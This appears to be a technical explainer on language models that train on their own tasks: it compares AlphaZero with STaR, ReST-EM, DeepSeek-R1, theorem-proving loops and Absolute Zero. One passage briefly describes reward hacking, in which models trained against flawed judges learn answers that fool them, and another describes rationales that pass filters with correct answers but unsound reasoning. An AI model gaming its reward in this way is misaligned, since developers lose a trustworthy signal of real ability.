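# Language models that train on tasks they set themselves: expert iteration, self-play and the AlphaZero comparison

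## What AlphaZero did and what a language model would need to repeat it

Self-play is training in which a program supplies its own opponent or its own tasks. Early examples in game-playing AI include Samuel's checkers program of 1959 and TD-Gammon, which reached world-champion level at backgammon in the 1990s (Plaat, Kosters and Preuss, 2020, *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*). The best-known success came in 2017, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games, and then AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. Both played far above human level.

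Large language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Researchers have been trying to train them with a loop like AlphaZero's, in which the model attempts problems, a checker accepts or rejects the answers, and the model trains on the accepted ones. In more ambitious versions, the model also writes the problems. If this worked as well for language models as it did for Go, the supply of human data would no longer limit what a model can learn. Whether it can work that well depends a good deal on the details of AlphaZero's loop.

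### The loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability $P(a)$ for each move $a$, plus a number $v$, which is a forecast of the result for the player to move. Its weights start out random, so at first both outputs are noise. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle that comes down to four steps:

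1. The network assigns probabilities to the moves in the current position.
2. A tree search improves on them. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which walks down the tree of possible continuations and at every step takes the move with the highest $Q(a) + U(a)$. $Q(a)$ is the average forecast over the positions already explored beneath that move. $U(a)$ is a bonus proportional to $P(a)/(1+N(a))$, where $N(a)$ counts earlier visits, so it steers the search towards moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages above.
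3. The program picks a move according to the visit counts, $\pi(a) \propto N(a)^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly it prefers the most visited move. It plays both sides like this to the end of the game, and the rules give the result $z$: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log P(a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

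The first term brings the forecast closer to the actual result, the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and the third only keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, and the search uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on that move. With $\tau = 1$, the training target for the move is 75%. After training, the next search starts with roughly the probabilities the last one produced, and the same 1,600 simulations improve on them.

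AlphaGo Zero played much better with search than without it, and the network learned from that difference. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, the finished program was rated 5,185. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055, slightly below the program that beat the European champion in 2015.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and gave it a more general name, expert iteration. They call the fast network the apprentice and the slow search the expert. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, the improved apprentice guides the expert's search, and the cycle repeats. They compare this to a human player whose slow analysis gradually turns into intuition, which improves the next analysis.

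They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A search with a trained network inside it won 97% of games against the same search without one. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search, for comparison, gave a win rate of only 56%. The final program, which knew nothing of Hex beyond the rules, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion, with equal numbers of simulations. (A newer MoHex existed but the team could not get hold of it, so they stopped short of claiming the best Hex program in the world.)

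Their analysis of how fast the apprentice improves also applies to language models. Each round can gain at most the gap between the apprentice and the expert, and the actual gain depends on how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. If the extra computation finds nothing better than the model's ordinary answers, more rounds won't improve the model. Expert iteration for language models usually replaces the tree search with the cruder method of sampling many answers and keeping the correct ones.

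### Three days, 21 days, 40 days

AlphaGo Zero's well-known training milestones come from two separate runs. In the shorter run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it surpassed the rating of AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after three days it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep, again starting from random weights, for 29 million games over 40 days. According to the magazine Discover, this second program took 21 days to reach the level of AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. By day 40 it had surpassed every earlier version, and it won a match against Master 89–11.

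Learning without human games was an advantage in Go, but a much smaller one than the 100–0 score suggests, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. When Silver and colleagues tested two of the design changes on a fixed set of games, each was worth around 600 Elo points. Two other comparisons better isolate the effect of human data. In the first, a network of the new design trained only on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. In the second, Master used the new design and the same learning algorithm but began from human games and kept some hand-made features. It finished 327 Elo points behind the self-taught player.

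Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that relied on properties of Go, such as its symmetry under rotation. They gave the resulting program, AlphaZero, the rules of chess, shogi and Go. It overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo in under two, and the Go program AlphaGo Lee after eight. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

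These are elapsed hours, during which 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated games in parallel, so the four hours of chess amount to some 20,000 chip-hours of self-play. Anthony and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero's training took about 100,000 times as much computation as their own Hex program. The speed therefore came partly from the algorithm and partly from the amount of hardware, which matters for the dispute over what AlphaGo Zero implies about AI progress in general.

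### Where a language model starts

AlphaZero started from random weights, but language models enter these loops after pretraining, in which developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting network is called a base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, pretrained the base model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) on 14.8 trillion tokens.

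AlphaZero could learn from random play because even two random Go players produce a winner, so every game carries some information from the start. A language model emitting random tokens would almost never produce a working program or a correct solution to an equation, and if the checker rejects every attempt, the model has nothing to learn from. DeepSeek-AI gives a similar account of pretraining, in which the base model can generate plausible candidates because it has seen so much mathematics and code, and later training picks out the good ones.

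That later training is often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at a task. Each attempt is a rollout. (In older Go programs the word meant something else, a fast random game that helped to judge a position; AlphaGo Zero does without those, as Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain.) A verifier, meaning whatever decides whether an answer is correct, scores each rollout, and training raises the probability of the answers it accepts. In symbols, the model $\pi_\theta$ learns to maximise the average of

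$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

where $v(x,y)$ is now the verifier's score for answer $y$ to task $x$, and the second term is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Before this, the score usually came from a second network that had learned to predict human preferences.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its base model in this way. The base model could already solve some problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and over 10,400 training steps the score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. These scores are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct; pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

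### What Go provides and what stands in for it

Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applies most directly to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players see everything. These games provide a perfect verifier, an opponent always of about equal strength, and a closed world that the rules fully describe. Language models have a partial substitute for each.

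**The verifier.** The rules of Go score any finished game correctly with very little computation. The nearest equivalents for language models include tests that a program must pass and exact matching of answers in mathematics, both listed in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). These checks work only for some tasks. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of its mathematics tasks because it could not easily determine whether a proof was correct, and used only problems with a final answer to match. Matching the final answer can still reward a model that reached the right number by bad reasoning.

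Where no such check exists, a majority vote among the model's own answers or the judgement of another model takes its place. Unlike scoring a game of Go by its rules, both methods make mistakes. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that people who examined 500 machine-written questions about images found 24% of the majority-vote labels and 18% of the model judge's labels wrong. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead a judge. The models averaged between 36% and 54% correct without written criteria, and between 64% and 84% with them. Those comparisons were designed to mislead, so ordinary error rates should be lower. But training against a flawed judge tends to produce the answers that fool it, which is known as reward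 hacking. DeepSeek avoided learned judges on its reasoning tasks for that reason.

In self-play the opponent is a copy of the program, so it improves at the same rate, and the program wins about half its games at every level from beginner to champion. Plaat and colleagues call this a natural form of curriculum learning, in which a learner trains on a sequence of tasks that ideally get harder as it improves. A fixed list of mathematics problems doesn't get harder, so a model that keeps improving will eventually find it too easy.

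The training rule behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero makes the cost of this plain. The model attempts each question 16 times, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If all 16 attempts at a task succeed, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the correctness score provides no signal. A task is therefore useful only if its solve rate $p$, the share of attempts that succeed, is well away from both 0 and 1.

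Self-play for language models therefore uses a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. Often the same model plays both roles. The proposer has to aim for the right level of difficulty, which a Go program gets automatically by playing against itself. When a program can check the answers, the solve rate shows how far the tasks were from that level. But Yu and colleagues point out that nobody has a good definition of difficulty for creative writing or scientific hypothesis-making.

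Language models can also play real two-player games, which restores both the equal opponent and the exact result. But people have written only a handful of suitable games. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write new games within fixed templates and trained a small model on them. The small model's average score on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9, but 17 of those 19.4 points came from imitating a larger model's self-play, before the small model began training on its own.

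**The closed world.** The rules of Go determine every legal move and the exact position that follows it. The search can therefore look many moves ahead without error, and a program that plays enough games will meet the kinds of situation it needs to handle. *SPADE* (2026) describes a language model's environment as "open-ended language". Programming languages and formal proof systems are more restricted parts of that environment, which helps explain why most of the work has used them. Outside them, a model that invents tasks can draw only on what it learned in pretraining.

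That stock seems surprisingly narrow. Yu and colleagues had several models each write 1,000 queries without examples, and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. The most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored 12.0 and 11.1. A standard pool of 175 seed instructions scored 20.0, and queries a model wrote while drawing on the whole pool scored 29.1. The models also differed markedly in what they asked about. This is one small experiment with one measure of variety, but it suggests that even tasks a model invents without examples are shaped by its training text.

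### Four kinds of human input

"Without human data" was a fairly exact claim for AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues even listed the knowledge that remained: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board and its symmetries. For a language model the same phrase can refer to any of four things:

1. **The text** behind the base model.
2. **The tasks** that the model trains on.
3. **The answers** to those tasks, whether full worked solutions or only final results.
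4. **The verifier**, including any tests, rules or judging criteria that people wrote for it.

| Human input | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books |
| Tasks | None beyond the empty board | About 80,000 questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic |
| Answers | None | Reference answers, but no worked solutions |
| Verifier | The rules of Go and a scoring method | Answer-matching rules, compilers and test cases |

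DeepSeek-AI describe their method as pure reinforcement learning. They removed the human-written reasoning, which is one part of the third input, and kept everything else in the right-hand column.

The four are not always easy to separate. For more than 7,000 programming-contest problems, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generate test cases. The company then used correct submissions to throw out invalid tests and incorrect submissions to find the tests that catch real mistakes, so a largely machine-made verifier depended on existing answers. The text is no longer purely human either. DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

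Projects in which a model sets its own tasks mostly target the second and third inputs. *OpenSIR* (2025) points out that two of them, Absolute Zero and SPIRAL, depend on external verifiers or on the rules of games. The wording of such papers can be misleading. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) lists a pretrained model and a reward function among its algorithm's requirements, so "data-free" fairly describes only the tasks and answers.

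## Training a model on its own correct answers

In the simplest loop, people supply the tasks and a way to check the answers, and the model supplies only the worked solutions. The model attempts every task in a collection, a verifier discards the wrong attempts, and the developers fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the small set that remains. The fine-tuned model then attempts the tasks again. In expert iteration's terms, the apprentice is the model answering once, and the expert is the same model with several tries and a verifier.

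### STaR

By 2022, researchers knew that language models answer questions better when they first write out their reasoning, known as a rationale. Human-written rationales were scarce and expensive, but large sets of questions with answers and no rationales already existed. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write the missing rationales.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The prompt contained about ten questions with rationales, or written-out reasoning, followed by a new question, and the model wrote a rationale and an answer. If the answer matched the known one, the rationale went into the training set. After each pass, the researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-J on that set, rather than the previous round's model, to limit overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to do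 well on new ones. They repeated the cycle until the scores stopped rising.

On its own, this loop stalls once the model solves no new questions, because questions it gets wrong contribute nothing to training. The team therefore included the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model to justify it, a step they call rationalization. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model only has to explain why. The team deleted this hint before training, so the model learned the rationale as though it had found the answer unaided.

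| GPT-J's accuracy | Everyday-knowledge questions (CommonsenseQA) | School word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with sample rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on bare answers | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this brought the small model almost level with a version of GPT-3 that had 30 times as many parameters and scored 73.0% after training on the answers alone. The word problems were much harder for the small model. After 46 rounds, the training set covered only 28.7% of them, and hints accounted for half a percentage point of that.

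In the addition experiments, the model without hints stayed poor at sums of any given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter. With hints, it could learn several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% in a single round. After 16 rounds it scored 89.5% overall, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written working. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, didn't improve, because it solved too few sums to learn from.

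### What the filter does to the model

Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to task $x$, and let $r(y)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The solve rate is the total probability of the correct answers:

$$p = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(y)$$

Throwing away the wrong answers, and rescaling the others so that their probabilities again add up to 1, turns the model's distribution into

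$$\pi'(y|x) = \frac{\pi(y|x)\,r(y)}{p}$$

Fine-tuning then moves the model towards $\pi'$. If $p = 0.2$, each correct answer is five times as likely under $\pi'$ as it was before, and each wrong answer has probability zero. A perfect fit would therefore raise the solve rate to 1 in one round on any task where $p > 0$. Where $p = 0$, the formula divides zero by zero, so $\pi'$ is undefined and fine-tuning has no target.

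Real loops also draw only a limited number of samples per task. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.2$, four samples give $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$, so about 40% of the time the model gets no correct answer to train on, even though it can solve the task. With 32 samples, the chance of this falls below one in a thousand. But if the model solves a task only once in a thousand attempts, 32 samples include a correct answer just 3% of the time, and an even chance of finding one requires about 700 samples. In practice, the barrier at $p = 0$ therefore extends to tasks with a small positive $p$.

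The loop can get past the barrier only because training on one task changes the model's answers to others, an effect the formula leaves out by treating each task separately. When GPT-J learned two-digit sums, its solve rate on three-digit sums rose from almost zero to a level that gave the next round enough correct answers to train on. This only works if the collection contains tasks slightly harder than the ones the model already solves.

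### ReST-EM

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applies the loop to much larger models, Google's PaLM 2 family. Its version, ReST-EM, is named after expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between reweighting samples and refitting a model to them. The filtering formula above is ReST-EM's reweighting step.

STaR took one answer per question, the one the model was most confident in. ReST-EM sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming tasks from the APPS dataset. It kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. Like STaR, it started each round of fine-tuning from the base model, but it used no hints.

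Singh and colleagues report that ReST-EM raised the test accuracy of PaLM 2-L, the largest model, by 6.34 percentage points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS. On MATH, most of the gain came in the first round, and accuracy reached 41% after the second and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily throughout, so the team suspects overfitting, which would also explain why APPS, with a third as many problems, was affected more.

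Repeating the loop helped more than just collecting more data. When the researchers sampled three times as many solutions from the base model and trained once, the score was 40.3%, 1.6 points below the score after three rounds. Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions also worked better than fine-tuning on human-written ones, in a comparison using about 5,000 problems with one solution each. The researchers guess that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would have written.

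Training raised the model's score on MATH less than majority voting did. The base model scored 44.02% when it answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer, while the trained model scored 41.9% with a single answer. With voting, the trained model reached 48.82%. Anthony and colleagues had argued that a round of expert iteration can gain at most the gap between apprentice and expert, and here three rounds did not close that gap.

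### Online reinforcement learning

STaR and ReST-EM are now mostly of historical interest. In both, the model stays fixed while it works through the whole collection of problems, and is trained only afterwards. Singh and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because training continuously on fresh samples took a lot of computation for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Online reinforcement learning does train continuously, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had applied it to a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

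According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time, used them for 16 small updates, and generated new ones with the updated weights. Its 10,400 updates took 650 rounds, compared with three rounds for ReST-EM. A task that becomes solvable early in training can start contributing to training within a few rounds, while the model's answers to it are still changing.

Wrong answers also acquired a use. ReST-EM throws them away, but DeepSeek's training rule scores each attempt against the average of its group of 16. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, and only correctness counts, each correct attempt receives a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. When a single attempt in 16 succeeds, its weight is about +3.9, and the 15 failures get −0.26 each. When 15 succeed, the one failure gets −3.9. Rare successes and rare mistakes therefore have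 the most influence. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero, so the barrier at $p = 0$ is still there. (Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training adds ability that the base model lacked or only makes its rare successes common.)

The biggest visible change was in the answers. STaR's rationales began as imitations of the ten in the prompt. DeepSeek told R1-Zero only to reason and then answer, and the model's reasoning grew throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, as it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. About four-fifths of the way through the run, DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and scores jumped. Some of the improvement therefore came from using more computation per answer. At the end of training, a majority vote still raised the AIME 2024 score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

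DeepSeek-R1 still used filtering, but as one stage in a longer process. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1's base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a mixture that included filtered samples, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The initial examples lowered performance on AIME, where an early version of R1 scored 59.0%, well below R1-Zero. The later stages raised the score to 79.8%.

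### Correct answers from bad reasoning

All of these methods reward a correct final answer, however the model got there. CommonsenseQA offers five choices per question. If a model reasons its way to the right choice on 25% of the questions and guesses on the rest, its guesses add another 15%, for a total of 40%. Lucky guesses then account for 15 of every 40 rationales that pass the filter. With only two choices, the share would be 60%. The filter multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same $1/p$, which strengthens the lucky guesses as much as the sound arguments.

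Zelikman and colleagues found many such rationales. A common type stated that the answer must have some property, asserted that one of the choices had it, and concluded that this choice was correct, without giving a reason. Hints can make the problem worse, because a model that already has the answer can write any reasoning that ends in it. In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues saw a substantial rise in solutions with correct answers and incorrect reasoning, so they left hints out.

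When Zelikman's group sampled GPT-J's answers more randomly instead of giving it hints, the results got consistently worse, and on addition the written working degenerated into nonsense. ReST-EM sampled PaLM 2's answers with similar randomness, and the model improved. A correct answer was probably better evidence of sound reasoning in ReST-EM, because PaLM 2 was a far stronger model and the answers to competition problems are hard to guess. This may explain the difference, but neither paper tested it.

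Training with STaR did not make the model's reasoning worse, at least on questions it could already answer. In a small study, 20 crowdworkers were 30% more likely to prefer the trained model's rationales to those GPT-J wrote before training.

### Theorems and the need for a curriculum

Formal mathematics offers a much stricter check. A proof assistant is a program in which people write theorems and proofs as code, and it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 774 million parameters to write proofs for a proof assistant called Lean. They saw the lack of an opponent as the main obstacle. A theorem prover faces a fixed list of statements, and if one is too hard, nothing in the setting produces an easier one to practise on. They therefore tried to supply a curriculum directly by giving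 the model statements at many levels of difficulty, without proofs.

The model suggests individual proof steps, and a search procedure assembles them into proofs. The search keeps a list of unfinished proofs, picks the one estimated to be closest to completion, and generates eight possible next steps with the model, repeating this up to 512 times. In each round, the model attempted about 25,000 theorems from Lean's library, and the team then retrained it on all the proofs found so far. After eight rounds, its success rate with a single search per theorem rose from 56.3% to 62.6% on library theorems it had not trained on. By then, the model had generated more than 90% of its training data.

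To test whether the learning mattered, they also ran a version that only searched, round after round, with the original model. Because retraining also uses computation, they adjusted the comparison to give the search-only version an equivalent amount of extra searching. The version that learned still did better, and its lead widened with more computation.

A second test used 5,600 machine-generated inequalities, built by combining well-known ones up to six levels deep. The team provided proofs only for 100 separate easy examples. Of the 800 inequalities at the deepest level, the search-only version proved none and the version that learned proved six. Six is a small number, but this is a clear case of a loop solving problems that search alone did not, with each level making the next one solvable.

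For high-school competition problems, the team had to create the curriculum by hand, translating 327 textbook exercises and competition problems into Lean. The model's single-search score on the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of such problems, was 25.9% before any of these rounds, 27.2% after training on the library theorems alone, and 29.6% after training that also included the inequalities and the translated problems. The model solved only 100 of the 327 statements, which the team took as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

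Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Thor* that repeating this for Isabelle, another proof assistant, would take 100 hours of human work to translate 300 problems and 500 hours on Google's AI chips for eight rounds. They were promoting an alternative that uses fewer resources, in which the model hands some proof steps to conventional theorem-proving software, so they had a reason to stress how much work this would take. Still, 20 minutes per problem does not seem excessive. At that rate, translating a set as large as the roughly 80,000 questions used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take 13 people about a year.

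Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, replaced that labour with machine translation. They used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to translate 3,908 problems from MATH into Isabelle. Only 38 of a sample of 150 translations (25.3%) were perfect, but 3,363 of the full set were grammatical, and the team used those for two rounds of expert iteration, starting from the Thor prover. The prover proved 782 statements in the first round and 1,011 in the second. Its score on the miniF2F test set rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after the first round and 35.2% after the second.

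These bad translations still helped, probably because a mistranslated problem is often a meaningful statement, just a different one. If the prover finds a proof, Isabelle confirms that it is valid, and a valid proof of the wrong theorem is still a good training example. A wrong answer key would do much more damage in a loop like ReST-EM, because it would reward wrong solutions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof later used machine translation on a far larger scale, but the problems still came from people.

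### Search over text

Polu's prover used a simpler relative of AlphaZero's tree search. This worked because a proof assistant, unlike ordinary written reasoning, shows after every step exactly what remains to be proved, much as a game board shows the position after every move.

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Lean-STaR*, ran into this difficulty when they combined the two. They applied STaR's hint to proofs, showing GPT-4 the correct next step and asking for the thought that would lead to it. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on some 50,000 of these thoughts, and followed this with two rounds of expert iteration. With 32 attempts per theorem, the score on miniF2F rose from 29.5% to 32.8% with the thoughts, and to 34.0% and 34.8% after the two rounds. But step-by-step search performed poorly. It ranked unfinished proofs by how probable the model found its own text, and once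 that text included informal thoughts, the team believes, its probability was no longer a good guide to quality. They fell back on sampling many separate attempts. (Lean does not check the thoughts, either. One published example contains an arithmetic error, which did no harm because Lean performed the actual calculation.)

DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-style tree search for R1 and abandoned it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two main reasons. First, there are far more possibilities to search than in Go. A Go board has 361 points, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and an answer can run to thousands of steps. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, which made the search likely to settle on a mediocre solution. Second, DeepSeek could not train a network to rate partial solutions as reliably as AlphaZero's rates positions. A partial solution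 may contain a mistake that the model will later correct, or it may look correct but never lead to an answer.

Searching over larger pieces of text reduces the number of choices. *DeepSearch* (2025) built a tree search into reinforcement learning and treated each stretch of 256 tokens as one move, so an answer of up to 16,384 tokens is at most 64 moves long. This length is a compromise, because longer moves gave the tree fewer branches and made it less likely to find a correct solution, while shorter moves make the tree deeper.

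Another option is to run the search where it works well and teach the results to a language model. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained descendants of AlphaZero on four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. For each position, a program recorded the search's top move, an alternative, a likely reply and what followed. It then replayed the moves to check them and wrote the result as text, producing 15,600 examples. The most successful training method resembles STaR's use of a hint. The language model answers a question about a position on its own, while a frozen copy of the model, which is also given the search record, assigns probabilities to each next token. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so that it learns to answer as if it had the record.

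Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, improved from 24.1% to 36.6% on average over six mathematics benchmarks, although this training data contained no mathematics. Its win rate at board games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. A control experiment makes it doubtful that search produced most of the mathematics gain. The same model, trained in the same way on moves from a simple rule-following program that did no searching, reached 33.9%, so search accounts for at most 2.7 of the 12.5 points. Stronger or differently trained models also gained much less. Qwen3-8B went from 74.9% to 75.0% with its reasoning mode on and from 48.3% to 51.4% with it off, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5% to 19.2%. The base model's large gain may come mostly from practice at working through a problem and giving an answer in the required form, which the other models had already had.

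## A model that sets its own programming tasks

A model that outgrows a fixed collection of problems needs harder ones. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, is a single language model that acts as both proposer and solver. It writes short Python programs, turns them into puzzles and tries to solve them. A Python interpreter checks both the puzzles and the answers, and each training step updates the model on both roles.

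The idea is older than language models. Zhao and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in the early 2000s explored a pair of agents in which one invents questions for the other. They cite asymmetric self-play (Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2018) for the proposer's reward. In that method, two copies of one agent, Alice and Bob, act in the same environment. Alice does something, and Bob has to repeat or undo it. Alice earns more reward the longer Bob takes compared with her, so she learns to pick tasks that are quick for her and slow for him. Because Alice has just done the task herself, Bob can usually do it too. The Absolute Zero Reasoner runs programs to get a similar guarantee that its tasks can be solved.

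### Three puzzles from one program

Each task comes from a triplet: a program $f$, an input $i$ and the output $o = f(i)$. In one of the paper's examples, the program replaces every number in a list according to a fixed code (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0, and 4 stays the same) and returns the sum. For the input [1, 2, 3], the output is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. Hiding one part of the triplet produces a task:

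- Deduction hides the output. The solver reads the program and the input, and has to predict 4.
- Abduction hides the input. The solver has to find a list for which the program returns 4. Python runs the program on whatever list the solver suggests, so [4] or [0, 0] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
- Induction hides the program. Here the proposer wrote ten inputs, and Python computed their outputs. The solver sees five of the pairs and has to write a program that also works on the other five, so memorising the visible pairs would fail.

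Infinitely many programs fit any five pairs, so for induction tasks the proposer also writes a short message to narrow the choice. The system doesn't check whether the message helps. In this example, the message reveals only that the function turns a list of integers into one integer.

The proposer does not need to know the answer to its own puzzle, because it writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. A model that invents a mathematics problem, however, must also solve it or rely on something like a majority vote. Programs also make it easy to set tasks that the proposer could not solve itself. Multiplying two large primes takes one line of Python, but recovering the primes from the product can be extremely difficult.

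A proposal must pass three checks before it becomes a task. The program must run on its input without an error and return something. It must not use any module on a banned list, which covers randomness, dates, subprocesses and parts of the operating system. It must also return the same output when Python runs it a second time, because the task needs a fixed answer. Two matching runs don't prove that a program is deterministic, since one that picked between two outputs at random would pass half the time, but the ban on Python's random module removes the obvious way to write such a program.

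### Starting from a function that does nothing

The only program that Zhao's team supplied was the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Before training starts, the base model writes new programs and inputs until it has 256 valid triplets, which go into a buffer, a growing store of past tasks. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six random triplets from the buffer and writes a program and input that differ from them. For induction, it takes a program from the buffer and writes new inputs and a message.
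2. Python checks the proposals and adds every valid one to the buffer, whether or not it earns a reward.
3. The solver attempts the new tasks, and Python marks its answers. Eight attempts at each task give an estimate of its solve rate, which determines the proposer's reward. If the proposer has produced too few valid tasks, older ones from the buffer fill the gap.
4. A single update changes the model's weights, using the results from both roles.

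The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong but readable answer, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. A proposal that fails the checks also counts as badly formatted. The model makes 64 proposals of each of the three types per step, so over 500 steps it can propose up to 96,000 tasks, somewhat more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on.

The update has to deal with six kinds of result, because there are two roles and three task types. DeepSeek's rule compares several attempts at the same question with one another. The Absolute Zero Reasoner compares each reward $r$ with the average for the same task type and role:

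$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{task, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task, role}}}$$

Suppose the solver gets 80% of deduction tasks right and 20% of induction tasks. If one average covered everything, most deduction answers would look good and most induction answers bad, because the task types differ in difficulty. Six separate averages, or baselines, remove that source of noise. The training objective has no penalty for drifting away from a reference model, unlike the one for verifiable rewards described earlier.

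The identity function contains almost no information, so the 256 starting programs must have come from what the model learned in pretraining. When the team instead seeded the buffer with human-written problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, coding scores rose faster at first but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended up lower. The team did give the model some guidance in its prompts, asking for puzzles that need "deep algorithmic reasoning" and suggesting ingredients such as trees, graphs and dynamic programming.

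The October 2025 revision of *Absolute Zero* still describes a model that improves "without relying on any external data". The abstract for the NeurIPS conference version is narrower and excludes only "external human or distillation data" (distillation means training on another model's answers). Even this narrower description is accurate only for training after pretraining.

### What the proposer earns

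The proposer should write tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible. If $\hat p$ is the share of the solver's $n$ attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat p = 0 \text{ or } \hat p = 1 \\ 1 - \hat p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The exception for $\hat p = 0$ is essential because impossible tasks would otherwise receive the highest reward. The formula already gives $1 - 1 = 0$ when $\hat p = 1$, so that exception makes no difference.

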